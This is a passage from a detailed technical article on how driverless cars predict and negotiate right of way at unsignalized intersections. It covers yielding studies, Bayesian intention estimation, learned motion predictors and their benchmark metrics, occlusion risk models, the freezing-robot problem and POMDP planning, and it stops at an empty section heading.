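The two constants came from fitting the model to twelve recorded approaches. With these values, the modelled car makes a rolling stop, slowing at the line without ever coming to rest. If it is 9 metres from the line and travelling at 6 metres a second, it crosses about 2 seconds later at roughly 1.3 metres a second, or 3 miles an hour.

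On twelve further approaches, the predicted time was wrong by 0.7 seconds on average. That is accurate enough to rank cars that arrive two or three seconds apart, but the model could easily misorder cars that arrive half a second apart, which is when people need to negotiate. When one driver braked abruptly in the middle of the approach, the prediction was about 2.5 seconds too early. Wyder reports that the method handled 90% of approaches, but with only twelve in the test, one more failure would lower the rate by eight percentage points.

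Human drivers also have only a rough idea of when each car arrives, but they can manage with it because a driver who misjudges the order sees the other car move and waits.

### When driverless cars misread an offer or make one by mistake

To find where this mutual adjustment breaks down, Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen analysed 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos filmed by enthusiasts riding in self-driving cars. The University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023) describes one case. A family of four stands at the kerb of a residential street with no pedestrian crossing. The car slows and the parents wave it on, but it stops beside them and stays there for 11 seconds. They start to cross, the car starts moving, and they jump back.

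The software didn't act on the wave, an explicit signal to go. The long stop then signalled to the family that the car was letting them cross, although the software had made no lasting decision to do so. Better gesture recognition might have solved the first problem, but the second would remain unless the planner accounted for how someone at the kerb interprets an 11-second stop.

In *Self-driving vehicles fall short on understanding social interactions*, Choi reports another case from the same research, which covered Waymo and Tesla cars. A self-driving car with the right of way at an intersection let five other cars go first. According to Brown, the other drivers had slowed down to offer it the turn, but the system did not recognize the offer from their timing.

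These videos are good evidence that such failures happen and of how they unfold. They don't show how often the failures happen, because people choose what to film and upload, and awkward encounters make better videos than uneventful ones. The researchers also didn't count how often human drivers confuse each other at the same junctions, and the software has changed since.

The more recent *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (Stockholm University, 2026) describes a similar problem, though without counts. In it, Brown, who has filmed driverless cars on American streets, says that they stop at a four-way intersection and then take a very long time to decide. When one moves, it sometimes starts at the same moment as another car and stops again. That second stop is probably worse than the first delay, because the other driver has now seen the car give way, go and give way again.

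His colleague Hannah Pelikan of Linköping University filmed driverless shuttle buses while riding in them. She argues that human interaction has no "time-out mode", so a vehicle that stops because its software is unsure still affects everyone around it. In her view, a car should recognise when people are making room for it and accelerate quickly. This would help with the five courteous drivers, but it makes a misreading more dangerous, since a driver may have slowed only to look for a house number. The car could test the offer at less risk with a short, gentle start that it can still abandon, as long as this doesn't turn into the stop-and-start pattern that Brown describes.

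Robotaxis may also be getting bolder. The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) quotes Sophia Yen, a San Francisco driver who followed two Waymos through a tunnel that September as they changed lanes together. She compared their driving to that of an aggressive New York taxi driver. If local drivers have learned to expect robotaxis to always wait, a bolder one will surprise them for a while, even if it drives well.

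Centro's *Waymo Robotaxi Tries to Cross 8 Lanes* (2026) describes a video of a robotaxi attempting a left turn across eight lanes. The car inched out without waiting for a large enough gap, crossed two lanes and stopped in the path of oncoming traffic while its passengers screamed. Drivers coming from the left eventually stopped, and the car continued to the median. A viewer can't tell from the video whether those drivers agreed to let the car go first or stopped only because it was in their way. Software trained to treat the turn as a successful negotiation may learn to block the road until other drivers give in.

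One viral video and one startled driver are weak evidence of how people generally treat robotaxis. A useful study would film the same junctions over several months and compare how often and how soon human drivers give way to robotaxis and to ordinary cars making the same manoeuvre.

### Whether drivers need eye contact

People decide who goes first through eye contact, small movements and timing, according to Stockholm University. *Agreeing to Cross* (2017), a study of drivers and pedestrians, adds that road users rely on hand gestures and body posture to resolve ambiguous situations. If eye contact were essential, a driverless car could never take a full part in these exchanges.

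Eye contact can explain only part of what happens between two cars, because the drivers are often too far apart to see each other's eyes. When both are 45 metres from the middle of a square crossroads, they are about 64 metres apart. At that distance, a person with normal eyesight can resolve detail about 19 millimetres across, and a human iris is only about 12 millimetres wide, so neither driver can see where the other is looking, though a turned head may be visible. Once both have stopped 6 metres from the middle, they are less than 9 metres apart and can see each other's eyes in good light if there is no glare on the windscreen. By then, they have already communicated much of what they intend through their speed and position.

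The later chapter by Weinreuter and colleagues cites earlier findings that drivers approaching deadlocks rely on implicit communication, meaning the movement of the cars themselves. Driverless taxis also get through junctions every day, so eye contact isn't essential. It is plausible that movement carries most of the information while cars are still approaching each other, but none of these studies measured its share. Eye contact and gestures probably matter more at walking pace, among pedestrians and in deadlocks where every car has stopped.

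### Whether local custom carries over

A company that has trained its software in one city needs to know how much of it will work in another. Some differences between places come from the law, such as Britain's lack of a default priority rule, and others from the street layout. Brown notes that American cities use four-way intersections where European cities more often have roundabouts. *Agreeing to Cross* also lists cultural differences among the things that make people's intentions hard to estimate.

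Behaviour can vary over much shorter distances. Smith, Thome and colleagues, in *An invariant may drive the decision to encroach at unsignalized intersections*, calculated the separation that remained each time a driver decided to turn across another road user's path. At any one intersection it was nearly the same across scenarios, although they had expected it to vary widely. It did differ from one intersection to another, so a model that learned an acceptable gap at one could misjudge drivers at another in the same town. But if each intersection does have its own stable value, a company may be able to measure it from a modest number of recorded turns.

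There is also evidence that much of drivers' behavior carries over from one place to another. Brown and colleagues found drivers using the same five elements, from gaps to stopping, in video from India, Spain, France, Chile and the United States. Wyder built a second model to predict which exit a car would take, fitted it with data from one ordinary four-way stop, and tested it at five junctions of different sizes and shapes. Over 544 recorded paths, it identified the correct exit 91.7% of the time, compared with 89.9% for a simpler model that extended the car's current motion, and did so in about 30% less distance.

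The model's weakest result came at a junction where the two halves of the main road don't line up. The distance within which 95% of paths became clear fell by only 17% there, from 8.7 metres to 7.2. The wide corners let drivers cut across on paths quite unlike those the model predicted. Skewed intersections with wide corners probably cause the same problem, so for this part of the task an unusual layout may be a bigger obstacle than a new city.

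Drivers in the same place also differ a great deal. Björklund and Åberg's four groups were all Swedish, and they ranged from drivers who always yielded to drivers who rarely did. Software that can handle that range in Gothenburg already has some of what it needs for a city with a different mix of drivers. It would still have to learn the new proportions, because a prediction that a driver will be cautious is more likely to be right where most drivers are cautious.

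Differences in local custom are therefore unlikely to make a model of yielding useless in a new place. Slowing early, stopping short and edging forward seem to mean similar things in many places, but the gap drivers will accept and the chance that they give way need to be measured again. None of these researchers tested the same model in two countries, so it is not yet clear from their work how much new data would have to be recorded in each city.

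## How software predicts another driver's next move

Engineers can learn from surveys and recordings how often drivers in a place give way. A driverless car needs the probability that one particular driver will give way, and it has to revise that probability as the other car moves. Bayes' rule determines how large each revision should be. Although many modern predictors never apply the rule explicitly, working through it by hand shows what information a prediction of yielding depends on.

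### From slowing down to a probability

Suppose that half of all drivers in the second car's position at the crossroads yield. This starting figure, 0.5, is the prior. The driverless car's sensors then record the second car slowing. Suppose also that 80% of drivers who are going to yield slow down at this distance, and that 30% of those who are going to go do so too, perhaps to check the side street. The probability that this driver will yield is now:

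(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.73

There is still a greater than 25% chance that the driver will go. The result also depends heavily on the prior. If only 30% of drivers on a broad street yield to a car from a narrow one, the same slowing raises the probability of yielding to only 0.53.

Tracking software may deliver a new speed measurement every tenth of a second. If a program treated a second reading of "slowing" as fresh evidence, the probability would rise to 0.88, and after twenty readings it would be almost exactly 1. This would be wrong because all twenty readings may come from one press of the brake pedal. Allowing for drivers to change their minds reduces this error. If the program assumes a 10% chance of a change between readings, the second reading gives 0.85, and further readings cannot raise the probability above about 0.94.

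### Comparing intention with expectation

*Evaluating Risk at Road Intersections by Detecting Conflicting Intentions* (Lefèvre, Laugier and Ibañez-Guzmán, 2012) describes a warning system for human drivers that infers what each driver intends to do. A map supplies a typical path for each permitted manoeuvre and the point on it where a driver would stop. The system uses a car's position, heading, speed and turn signal to estimate which path the driver intends to follow and whether the driver intends to stop. It assumes a 90% chance that each intention stays the same from one update to the next.

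The system separately estimates whether the driver should stop. It calculates when the car will reach its stop point and when each vehicle with priority will arrive, and finds the shortest gap. A statistical model of gap acceptance, a driver's decision about whether a gap is long enough to use, then gives the probability that this gap is too short. Risk is the probability that the driver intends to go when expected to stop. If there is a 27% chance that the driver intends to go and a 90% chance that the gap is too short, and the two are independent, the risk is about 24%.

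This takes less computation than predicting every car's path and checking each pair for collisions. It also distinguishes a driver who goes because the way is clear from one who goes when they should wait. But the expectation comes only partly from the law. *Intention-Aware Risk Estimation for General Traffic Situations, and Application to Intersection Safety* (2013), a follow-up by the same researchers, notes that French law has no formula for when a driver may enter, so it uses the gaps that drivers typically accept.

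The 2012 system predicted all 320 simulated collisions at least half a second ahead. Warnings came a second earlier on average when the other driver ran a stop sign than when the driver stopped and then wrongly pulled out, because a stopped car shows no sign of pulling out until it accelerates. A robotaxi with priority can control only its own brakes. In the simulations, automatic braking by the car with priority would have prevented 75% of the collisions caused by running the stop sign but only 30% of those caused by pulling out after stopping, so a correct prediction can come too late to be useful.

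Lefèvre and colleagues also ran 90 trials with real cars at a T-junction, and every warning came early enough for the driver to brake. The conditions helped, because the cars sent each other their positions and speeds by radio, the drivers were ready for a warning, and those with priority stayed below 40 kilometres an hour.

The 2013 version made no errors on 240 simulated collisions and 240 safe crossings. But in every safe crossing, the cars passed the point where their paths met at least three seconds apart, so the test included no close but harmless encounters, which are routine in dense city traffic. All the collisions that the system detected less than 1.5 seconds ahead involved left turns across oncoming traffic. Lefèvre and colleagues attribute these late detections to the lack of a marking showing where turning drivers should wait, which makes their behaviour more varied. An unmarked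 crossroads has no such marking on any arm, so drivers' intentions there are probably hard to infer for the same reason.

### How a learned predictor works

Lefèvre and colleagues chose their variables by hand, but most current predictors are neural networks that learn from recordings which features of a scene are useful. Waymo's *Motion Prediction*, an open competition, sets a typical task. The software must use a map and one second of tracks to predict the positions of up to eight road users over the next eight seconds. If the second car brakes at 2 metres per second squared, one second of tracks shows it slowing only from 11 to 9 metres per second.

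*Mode-as-Sequence* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual inputs to prediction software. The software receives a track for each road user, which is a series of positions, speeds and headings, along with the road user's size and type. It receives the map as short line segments labelled with the traffic rules that apply to them. At a signalled junction, the state of the lights would also be an input, but an unmarked crossroads has no lights.

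An encoder converts all of this into a list of numbers for each road user and piece of map. Most recent encoders use attention. For the second car, the network computes a weight for each nearby road user and piece of map, then combines their lists in those proportions. The driverless car on a crossing path might get a weight of 0.6 and a parked van 0.05. Training determines how the network computes the weights, so engineers don't have to write a rule about which vehicles are relevant.

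A decoder then produces several possible futures, often six, each with a path and a confidence score. The scores need not add up to 1, because many benchmarks use only their order. Engineers can't treat a score of 0.73 for yielding as a 73% chance until they have checked that about 73% of drivers with that score yield. The order should also be stable, because if "yield" and "go" switch places every tenth of a second, the planner may alternate between braking and releasing the brakes.

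In one approach, from *Bridging Predictive Uncertainty and Safe Action* (2026), a predictor samples candidate futures for the surrounding cars, and a planner uses them to compute the driverless car's path over the next five seconds. In the paper's closed-loop test, the other cars follow their recorded paths and don't react to the driverless car.

Training a predictor is difficult because each recording shows only one of the possible outcomes. A common method, winner-takes-all, adjusts only the predicted path closest to the recorded one. The other paths receive little training and often become near-copies of one another, a fault called mode collapse. A predictor with this fault could produce six paths in which the other car goes and none in which it yields.

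Zhou and colleagues have the network produce candidate paths one at a time, each depending on those before it. Training rewards the first candidate that comes close enough to the recorded path and lowers the scores of the rest, which encourages later candidates to cover other possibilities. Compared with winner-takes-all training on the same network, this reduced the share of cases that every candidate missed from 15.0% to 14.6%. Covering more possibilities partly conflicts with predicting the most accurate path, and the average position error of the best candidate rose slightly, from 0.56 to 0.57 metres.

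Some predictors, such as MotionLM and Trajeglish, generate a path piece by piece, much as a language model generates text. They use a fixed vocabulary of short movements, called tokens. One token might represent half a second of gentle braking in a straight line. The network predicts one token at a time, so later predictions can account for lanes and vehicles that become relevant as the car moves. However, a wrong early token can make the rest of the path wrong.

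*MoCAR* (Xu, Cheng and Sester, 2026) replaces the fixed vocabulary with continuous codes, which preserve small differences between movements. It describes each piece of path relative to the car's position and heading at the end of that piece. A gentle right-hand bend therefore has the same description whichever way the street runs, which should help the network apply what it has learned to skewed junctions. The model also performed well on an older dataset, Argoverse 1, without further training. This is limited evidence about how it would perform in unfamiliar places, because the training data and Argoverse 1 both come from American cities.

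### Predicting two drivers together

Suppose two other cars meet at the crossroads while the driverless car waits. Either may go first, but they almost never go at once. A predictor that treats them separately might correctly give each a 50% chance of going. Multiplying these figures gives a 25% chance that both go and a 25% chance that both wait, although the real chance of each outcome may be 1% or 2%. The driverless car would then plan for a crash or a gap that is very unlikely.

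A joint predictor produces candidate futures for the whole scene. In one candidate, the first car goes and the second waits, and in another, the second goes first. *SHARP* (2026) notes that scoring several road users together is close to what real driving requires. But joint training has its own form of mode collapse. *IMR* (2026) shows scenes in which a network trained only on whole-scene error produced no candidate that matched what happened. The paper reduces this problem by also training the network on the error in each vehicle's own path.

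Even a good joint predictor can produce too few candidate scenes to cover what two drivers might do. At a crossroads, each driver has three exits and can either go now or yield first, which makes six combinations even if speed is ignored. Two drivers have 36 combinations between them. Many will be unlikely, but a predictor limited to six scenes has to leave out most of the 36.

### Why a small error can hide a wrong answer

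Researchers mostly score predictors by the distance between the predicted and actual positions. This distance at one moment is the displacement error, and its average over the whole forecast is the average displacement error. A predictor that produces several candidate forecasts is usually scored by the minimum average displacement error, or minADE, which counts only the best candidate. The miss rate is the share of cases in which no candidate ends within a set distance of the actual endpoint, commonly 2 metres, as in *HiMAP* (2026).

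Suppose that the second car is 7 metres from the area where the two paths cross, and its driver is braking to yield. After 1, 2 and 3 seconds it has travelled 3, 5 and 6 metres, and it stops just beyond that. A predictor offers two candidates:

| Time | Actual distance | Candidate A | Error of A | Candidate B | Error of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 3 m | 3 m | 0 m | 3 m | 0 m |
| 2 seconds | 5 m | 5.5 m | 0.5 m | 7 m | 2 m |
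| 3 seconds | 6 m | 7.5 m | 1.5 m | 12 m | 6 m |

Candidate A has an average error of 0.67 metres and B has one of 2.67 metres, so the minADE is 0.67 metres. A's endpoint is off by 1.5 metres, which is within the 2-metre limit, so this case isn't a miss. If one case in ten had no candidate within that limit, the miss rate would be 10%. These scores are good even though both candidates wrongly have the second car driving into the crossing area. Its driver stopped short of it, and whether the car would enter was the only thing the planner needed to determine.

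Taking the minimum can also hide poorly assigned probabilities. A predictor might give a 95% chance to the second car going and 5% to it yielding. If the driver yields exactly along the predicted path, the minADE is zero, even though the planner would have acted on a forecast that the driver would almost certainly go.

A more useful measure for this purpose would compare who entered first at each encounter with the probability the software gave beforehand. The Brier score does this by squaring the difference. If the software gives a 73% chance that the driver will yield, the penalty is 0.07 if the driver yields and 0.53 if the driver goes.

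### Results on the public benchmarks

Argoverse 2 contains 250,000 recorded scenes from six cities, and its task is to forecast six seconds of motion from five seconds of history. The Waymo figures below are averages over forecasts of three, five and eight seconds. The two benchmarks use different definitions of a miss, so their miss rates are not directly comparable.

| Benchmark | Model | Final error, best of six | Miss rate |
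|---|---|---|---|
| Argoverse 2, one road user | DONUT, as Xu and colleagues report it | 1.16 m | 14% |
| Waymo, one road user | ModeSeq, from Zhou and colleagues | 1.08 m | 12% |
| Waymo, interacting road users | Parallel ModeSeq, from Zhou and colleagues | 1.69 m | 38% |

*PanguMotion* (2026) treats the error of the single most probable path as the better guide to practical decisions, because the planner doesn't know in advance which of the six candidates will be most accurate. For DONUT, this error is about 4.1 metres after six seconds, roughly the length of a car. With an error of that size along the street, the software could predict that a car will be waiting at the corner when it will already be in the autonomous vehicle's path.

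Argoverse also adds the Brier penalty, (1 − *p*)², to the final error, where *p* is the probability given to the closest path. DONUT's average penalty is 0.63. Giving all six paths the same probability would result in 0.69, so the model is only slightly better than an even guess at picking the closest of its own paths. Much of the penalty may be harmless, because several paths can show the same manoeuvre at slightly different speeds. The average doesn't distinguish those cases from confusion between yielding and going.

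In Waymo's *Interaction Prediction*, software forecasts the movements of two road users jointly. The forecast succeeds only if at least one of its six candidate scenes places both users near their actual final positions. If the two forecasts failed independently, each 12% of the time, at least one would fail in about 23% of cases. The reported miss rate is much higher, at 38%, probably because Waymo selects pairs for interesting behaviour and because six scenes must cover the combinations of both drivers' choices. Simple baselines do far worse, with a miss rate of 78% for Waymo's own, so the technique has improved a great deal, but errors are still common in the encounters where a driverless car most needs accurate forecasts.

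Waymo ranks entries by soft mAP, which is higher when a predictor gives its highest scores to paths that turn out to be right. The measure averages results over types of path, such as straight, left turn, U-turn and stationary. A driver who yields and then crosses counts as "straight", as does one who never slows down. These categories therefore can't show how well a model predicts yielding or performs at skewed junctions.

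Other work gives some indication of how road shape affects prediction. Xu and colleagues report better performance in scenes with many turns. In their review, *Autonomous Driving at Unsignalized Intersections*, Al-Sharman, Edes and colleagues (2023) list a network that classified drivers' intentions with 100% accuracy on one set of recordings and another that reached 85% across intersections of different types and shapes. The networks and recordings differed, so road shape may explain only part of the gap. They conclude that nobody has yet developed a robust decision-making method for real unsignalized intersections.

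### What goes wrong at odd junctions

A map helps a predictor because most drivers follow lanes. A straight lane and a right-turn lane lead to different places, so the software can rule out most other positions a car might reach. Mapped centrelines can mislead it where lanes are poorly defined. Lefèvre and colleagues' system considers only the paths on its map, so it would have the same problem at wide corners as Wyder's exit predictor. A learned predictor can produce a path away from the centreline, but it will probably give that path a low score if nearly all its training examples stayed close to a centreline.

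Some researchers leave out the map. *Intra-Agent Motion and Inter-Agent Relation Learning for Map-Free Trajectory Prediction* (2025) predicts from the movement of road users and the relations between them. Errors in a map can't affect such a model, but it has to infer a bend or a side street from the way cars have moved, which is hardest on an empty street. The model also still depends on familiar road layouts, because its recordings come from Miami and Pittsburgh, where drivers' paths reflect the local lanes.

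Skew also makes slowing a weaker sign that a driver will yield. At the square crossroads, a right turn might follow a curve with a radius of 8 metres. If drivers accept 2 metres per second squared of sideways acceleration, they take it at about 4 metres a second, or 9 miles an hour. At the skewed crossing, the right turn is only 50 degrees and might have a radius of 20 metres, so drivers can take it at 14 miles an hour. A car that slows from 25 to 15 miles an hour is close to that turning speed and may not be yielding. If 60% of "go" drivers slow down there instead of 30%, the probability of yielding in the Bayesian example falls from 0.73 to 0.57.

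The turn also takes longer to show in the car's path. A car on the tighter curve is a metre to the side of the straight path after about 4 metres, while a car on the gentler curve takes more than 6 metres to get that far. Until then, several paths remain plausible, and the predictor should keep all of them. A planner that uses only the highest-scoring path could commit the autonomous vehicle too early.

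A predictor has fewer examples of such places to learn from. Research settings can be even simpler. In *Biased-Attention Guided Risk Prediction for Safe Decision-Making at Unsignalized Intersections*, Dong and Guo (2025) simulate a regular four-way junction with at least three lanes on each road. Nobody turns right, and each lane serves a single movement, so a car's lane shows which way it will go. That cue is missing on a residential street with one lane in each direction, so success in the simulation is weak evidence that the method would work there.

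### Predicting traffic that the car can't see

A house on the corner can hide another car completely. Software that relies on tracking each car can't predict what the hidden one will do, because it has no track for it. *Probabilistic Risk Metrics for Navigating Occluded Intersections* (McGill, Rosman and colleagues, 2019), from a project by MIT and the Toyota Research Institute, describes a method that predicts what might be on each piece of road instead of following individual cars.

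The model divides every lane into short segments and tracks the probability that a car occupies each one, including those the sensors can't see. It multiplies this by the chance that a car there would lead to an incident, such as a crash, a near miss or sudden braking. That chance is 0 if the car is too far away to arrive before the driverless car has cleared the junction, and 1 if it is too close to stop comfortably. Between these distances, the chance falls exponentially as distance increases, because a driver farther away has more time to notice the driverless car. The driverless car may go when the sum over all segments is below a threshold, which was 0.02 in the tests.

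Suppose that a house hides three road segments, each with a 5% chance of containing a car, and that the chances of an incident if a car is there are 1, 0.6 and 0.2. The total risk is 0.05 × 1.8, or 0.09, so the driverless car creeps forward until it can see all three segments. Its sensors report them empty. In the model, sensors detect 85% of cars and wrongly report a car in 5% of empty segments, so one empty reading reduces the 5% chance to about 0.8%. The total risk falls to 0.015, and the driverless car can go.

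McGill and colleagues tested the occlusion model on one-tenth-scale cars turning left into a two-lane road where six other cars drove in a loop. They compared it with a simpler program that went whenever it detected a long enough gap. In trials where a human controlled the speed and the software could intervene, 80% of 50 turns were completed without contact using the occlusion model, compared with 70% of 40 using the gap program. With samples this small, the difference could easily be due to chance.

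Neither the occlusion model nor the gap program did better in every setting. With traffic at 0.75 metres a second and no human involved, the occlusion model succeeded in 90% of turns and the gap program in 70%. When the researchers slowed the traffic to 0.5 metres a second, the occlusion model fell to 70%, and the gap program collided on every turn when other cars were near. They then retuned the gap program to wait for a larger gap, and it succeeded in 80% of turns, compared with 70% for the occlusion model. The gap program's overall figure appears to leave out the setting in which it always failed, so the overall comparison may understate the occlusion model's advantage over a badly tuned gap program.

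MIT News' *Better autonomous “reasoning” at tricky intersections* reports that the model would need far more rigorous testing before use in production vehicles. A robotaxi would also need a much lower risk threshold. The researchers set the total risk at 0.02 so that the car wouldn't wait forever, but this permits up to one expected incident in every 50 turns. With a lower threshold, a car at a badly obstructed corner might never go unless it crept far enough to put its bumper in the other driver's path.

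### When the prediction is only implicit

Even a learned driving policy that outputs only steering and acceleration relies on an assumption about whether another driver will yield. If it steers the car into a crossroads while another car is approaching, it behaves as though the other driver will wait or the gap is long enough.

An engineer can't infer the software's predicted probability from the car's action alone. If a crash counts as 1,000 times worse than waiting, going is worthwhile only when the chance that the other driver also goes is below 0.1%. A policy that goes may be very confident in its prediction that the other driver will wait, or training may have given crashes too little weight. The car moves the same way in either case, although the two faults need different corrections.

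Many end-to-end systems avoid this difficulty by keeping a prediction that engineers can log. Zhou and colleagues cite two designs, UniAD and VAD, that train prediction and planning jointly. Engineers still have to check that the planned path depends on the logged predictions. If changing a forecast from "yield" to "go" leaves the plan unchanged, the network is getting its information about the other driver from something other than the forecast, and even an accurate logged forecast does little to explain why the car moved.

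If a network doesn't output a readable prediction, engineers can train a small classifier, called a probe, on its internal activity. A probe that correctly identifies which drivers will yield shows that the network contains this information, but not that the driving policy uses it. To test whether the policy does, engineers have to alter the relevant activity and observe whether the car's path changes.

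Some driving models of 2025 and 2026 also write out their reasoning in words. An investigator can easily check a sentence such as "the car on the right is slowing to let me pass" against a recording. If that car was slowing for a parked van, the investigator can identify the mistake without interpreting the network's internal numbers. *Enhanced Motion Forecasting with Plug-and-Play Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) gives a language model a smaller role, adding it to an existing motion predictor and leaving the driving to other software.

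The explanation a driverless car writes for its action may not be the real reason for it. A network trained on human explanations can learn to write a plausible one for a path it would have chosen anyway. Engineers can test this by keeping the scene the same and changing the explanation to "the car on the right is not slowing". If the driverless car still pulls out, the explanation did not determine its action. Even when the path does change, the explanation doesn't give the planner the probability it needs, because "slowing to let me pass" could describe a 73% chance of yielding or a 99.9% one.

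## Planning in dense traffic, where each driver reacts to the other

If a driverless car is waiting to turn left across a busy street, its software might give the next oncoming driver a 95% chance of going straight. The car waits, and the driver goes straight, as predicted. But that prediction covers only what the driver would do if the car stayed where it was. The planner also needs a prediction of what the driver would do if the car edged forward. Without it, the car may never turn, even if the software predicts every oncoming driver correctly.

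This is why predicting first and planning second fails in dense traffic. It causes few problems in light traffic, because a long gap soon opens whatever the drivers do.

### How long a car waits if nobody makes room

Suppose that the turn takes five seconds and the planner wants a margin of two more, so the car needs a gap of 7 seconds. Oncoming cars arrive at random, 3 seconds apart on average, which means that the gaps between them follow an exponential distribution. The chance that a gap lasts at least *T* seconds is then e^(−T/3), or 9.7% for 7 seconds. The average number of gaps the car rejects before one is long enough is:

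e^(7/3) − 1 = 9.3

The car waits about 21 seconds on average, and in roughly one turn in eight it rejects 20 gaps or more.

If oncoming drivers slow down when they see the car start to turn, so that a gap of 4 seconds is enough, the car can use about 26% of gaps. It rejects about three on average and waits a little over 4 seconds. A driver who is 4 seconds away at 25 miles an hour can arrive 3 seconds later by braking at about 1.4 metres per second squared, less than half the rate of firm braking.

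The calculation assumes that each gap is independent of the last, that the car measures a gap correctly as it opens and starts at once, and that the traffic never thins out. The 4-second version also assumes that every driver cooperates. Real cars can't follow each other zero seconds apart. If every gap lasts at least 1 second and the average is still 3, a car that needs 7 seconds rejects about 19 gaps, while one that needs 4 still rejects only three or four, so the simple model probably understates how much cooperation matters in a steady stream. Traffic lights further up the street make cooperation matter less, because they bunch the cars and leave long gaps between the bunches.

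### The freezing-robot argument

Roboticists met the extreme form of this problem in crowds of pedestrians. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the Robot*, called it the freezing robot problem: beyond a certain level of complexity, the planner judges every path forward unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless evasive moves. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, his doctoral thesis, sets out the argument in full:

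1. The planner scores each possible path by its length plus a penalty for colliding with anyone, and chooses the path with the lowest expected cost.
2. It predicts where people will walk without considering the robot's path, so nothing the robot does can change the prediction.
3. Suppose that these predictions are perfect. The robot must then fit its path into whatever space the people's fixed paths leave free.
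4. Each extra person in a room of fixed size uses up some of that space, so the cost of even the best path rises as the crowd grows.
5. Uncertainty makes this worse, because the robot has to allow for more places where each person might be.
6. Above some density, every path therefore costs too much, and the robot freezes.

People cross the same crowded rooms without freezing, so one of the premises must be wrong, and Trautman rejects the second. People make room for one another as they walk, which he calls joint collision avoidance. A planner that leaves this out will miss paths that exist.

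The third step is the important one, because many engineers had blamed uncertainty in the predictions. With a simple predictor, the area where a person might be grows with each second of the forecast, until it covers the whole room. More precise predictions help in a sparse crowd, but if three people are walking towards the robot shoulder to shoulder, even an exact forecast of their present course leaves no way through, although they would move apart if the robot kept coming. In one of Trautman's runs, the robot hit a wall while trying to get out of people's way.

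"Perfect" prediction in this argument means knowing one fixed path for each person. A perfect forecast of how each person would respond to each possible move by the robot would solve the problem, so the argument doesn't count against prediction in general. The fourth step doesn't establish the density at which freezing begins. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) argues that a milder form of freezing starts well before the robot stops. It cites one study in which performance was three times worse at between 0.2 and 0.55 people per square metre, and another in which robots didn't fully freeze until 0.55. Its example of the overcautious form is an autonomous vehicle creeping across an intersection.

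Trautman's remedy is to predict the robot and the people together. His model starts with separate forecasts for everyone, including the robot. It then multiplies the probability of each combined future by a factor for every pair at every moment:

1 − α exp(−d² / 2h²)

Here *d* is the distance between the two, *h* sets how much room they keep, and α sets how strongly they avoid each other. With α at 0.99, a future in which two of them collide keeps 1% of its probability. If they pass at distance *h*, it keeps 40%, and at three times that distance it keeps 99%. In the most probable remaining futures, everybody bends their path a little, and the robot follows its own part of the best one. If somebody doesn't bend their path, new observations outweigh the expectation that they will, and the robot goes around them.

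Trautman tested this with a robot in a Caltech dining hall at lunchtime, over 488 runs. At close to one person per square metre, the fullest version of his planner did about as well as people steering the robot by remote control. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. This is good evidence for robots that move at walking pace and have overhead cameras to track the crowd. A car has more momentum and can't sidestep, and traffic law may give the other driver priority, so the result supports the principle of planning for cooperation more than any particular planner for cars.

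A robot can also reduce freezing without relying on cooperation. In *Frozone*, Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues (2020) have their robot predict where pedestrians will leave it stuck or in the way, then steer around that zone. They report over 80% less freezing in challenging indoor scenes. This works if the robot has another way to go, but a car waiting to turn left must eventually cross the oncoming lane.

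### Moving in order to learn

Trautman's planner chooses the best path on present evidence and plans again when new observations arrive, but it ignores the value of the information a move would reveal. A planner can account for that value by modeling the decision as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which part of the situation, such as another driver's intention, is hidden. A POMDP planner keeps a belief, which is a probability for each possible hidden state, and updates it by Bayes' rule. It then picks the action with the best expected total reward, including the benefit of deciding later with better information.

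Suppose the driverless car at the crossroads gives the second driver a 73% chance of yielding. The car assigns a penalty of 1 to waiting, 1,000 to a crash and 0.2 to inching forward. Going at once has an expected penalty of 270, so the car should wait unless it can learn more. Suppose that when the car inches forward, 95% of drivers who mean to yield stop, but only 0.1% of those who mean to go stop. If the driver stops, the chance that they will go after all falls to 0.04%. The car can therefore inch forward, then go if the driver stops and wait if they don't. This has an expected penalty of 0.78, compared with 1 for waiting from the start.

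The benefit disappears if the other driver's response is less informative. If one in 100 of the drivers who mean to go also stops briefly, the chance that a driver who stops still means to go is about 0.4%, which is too high for the car to go. The car has then lost 0.2 units without learning anything it can use.

Kollarčík and Hanzálek (2024), in *Parameter Adjustments in POMDP-Based Trajectory Planning for Unsignalized Intersections*, measured how much computing such a planner needs. They simulated a roundabout and a three-way junction using traffic recorded from the air. Their software describes each of the other cars by its speed, the path its driver intends to take and its position along that path. It makes 300 random guesses about these values, called particles. From these it simulates 3,000 sequences of actions and observations, called episodes, up to five steps ahead. At each step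 the autonomous car can brake at 1 or 2 metres per second squared, hold its speed or accelerate at 1 metre per second squared. The planner chooses the first action that led to the best average reward across the simulations, carries it out, observes the result and plans again.

At the roundabout, the car often crashed if the planner looked only one step ahead and the steps were half a second or shorter. Looking two steps ahead was enough to prevent these frequent crashes. Crashes were also common with 100 or fewer particles, or with 500 or fewer episodes. Above these thresholds, more computing brought little improvement.

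At the three-way junction, a car with priority was approaching but turned off before the paths met. The planner couldn't predict the turn, so it slowed down to observe what the car would do, which reduced its reward somewhat. With settings that had caused crashes at the roundabout, the planner ignored the danger and so scored higher here. An engineer who tuned the planner on this junction alone would have chosen those unsafe settings.

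The computing time the method needs is a serious objection to it. On a laptop, the standard settings took 75% of the available time with one-second steps, 125% with half-second steps and 300% with quarter-second steps. Only the version with one-second steps kept up with the traffic, and a car at 25 miles an hour travels 11 metres in a second. The planners that Tiwari and colleagues compared took only about 0.02 to 0.05 seconds per decision, but they chose only whether to advise stopping, yielding or going. Robotaxis carry much faster computers than a laptop, but they also meet more people. If each driver has six combinations of exit and timing, five drivers have 7,776 joint combinations, and 300 particles can cover only a small share of those.

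The simulations also left out what makes dense traffic hard, because the recorded cars didn't react to the driverless one. Kollarčík and Hanzálek consider this acceptable when the driverless car is supposed to yield. Their results are therefore evidence that the planner can yield sensibly under uncertainty, but they don't show that it can get other drivers to make room.

### A game with two stable outcomes

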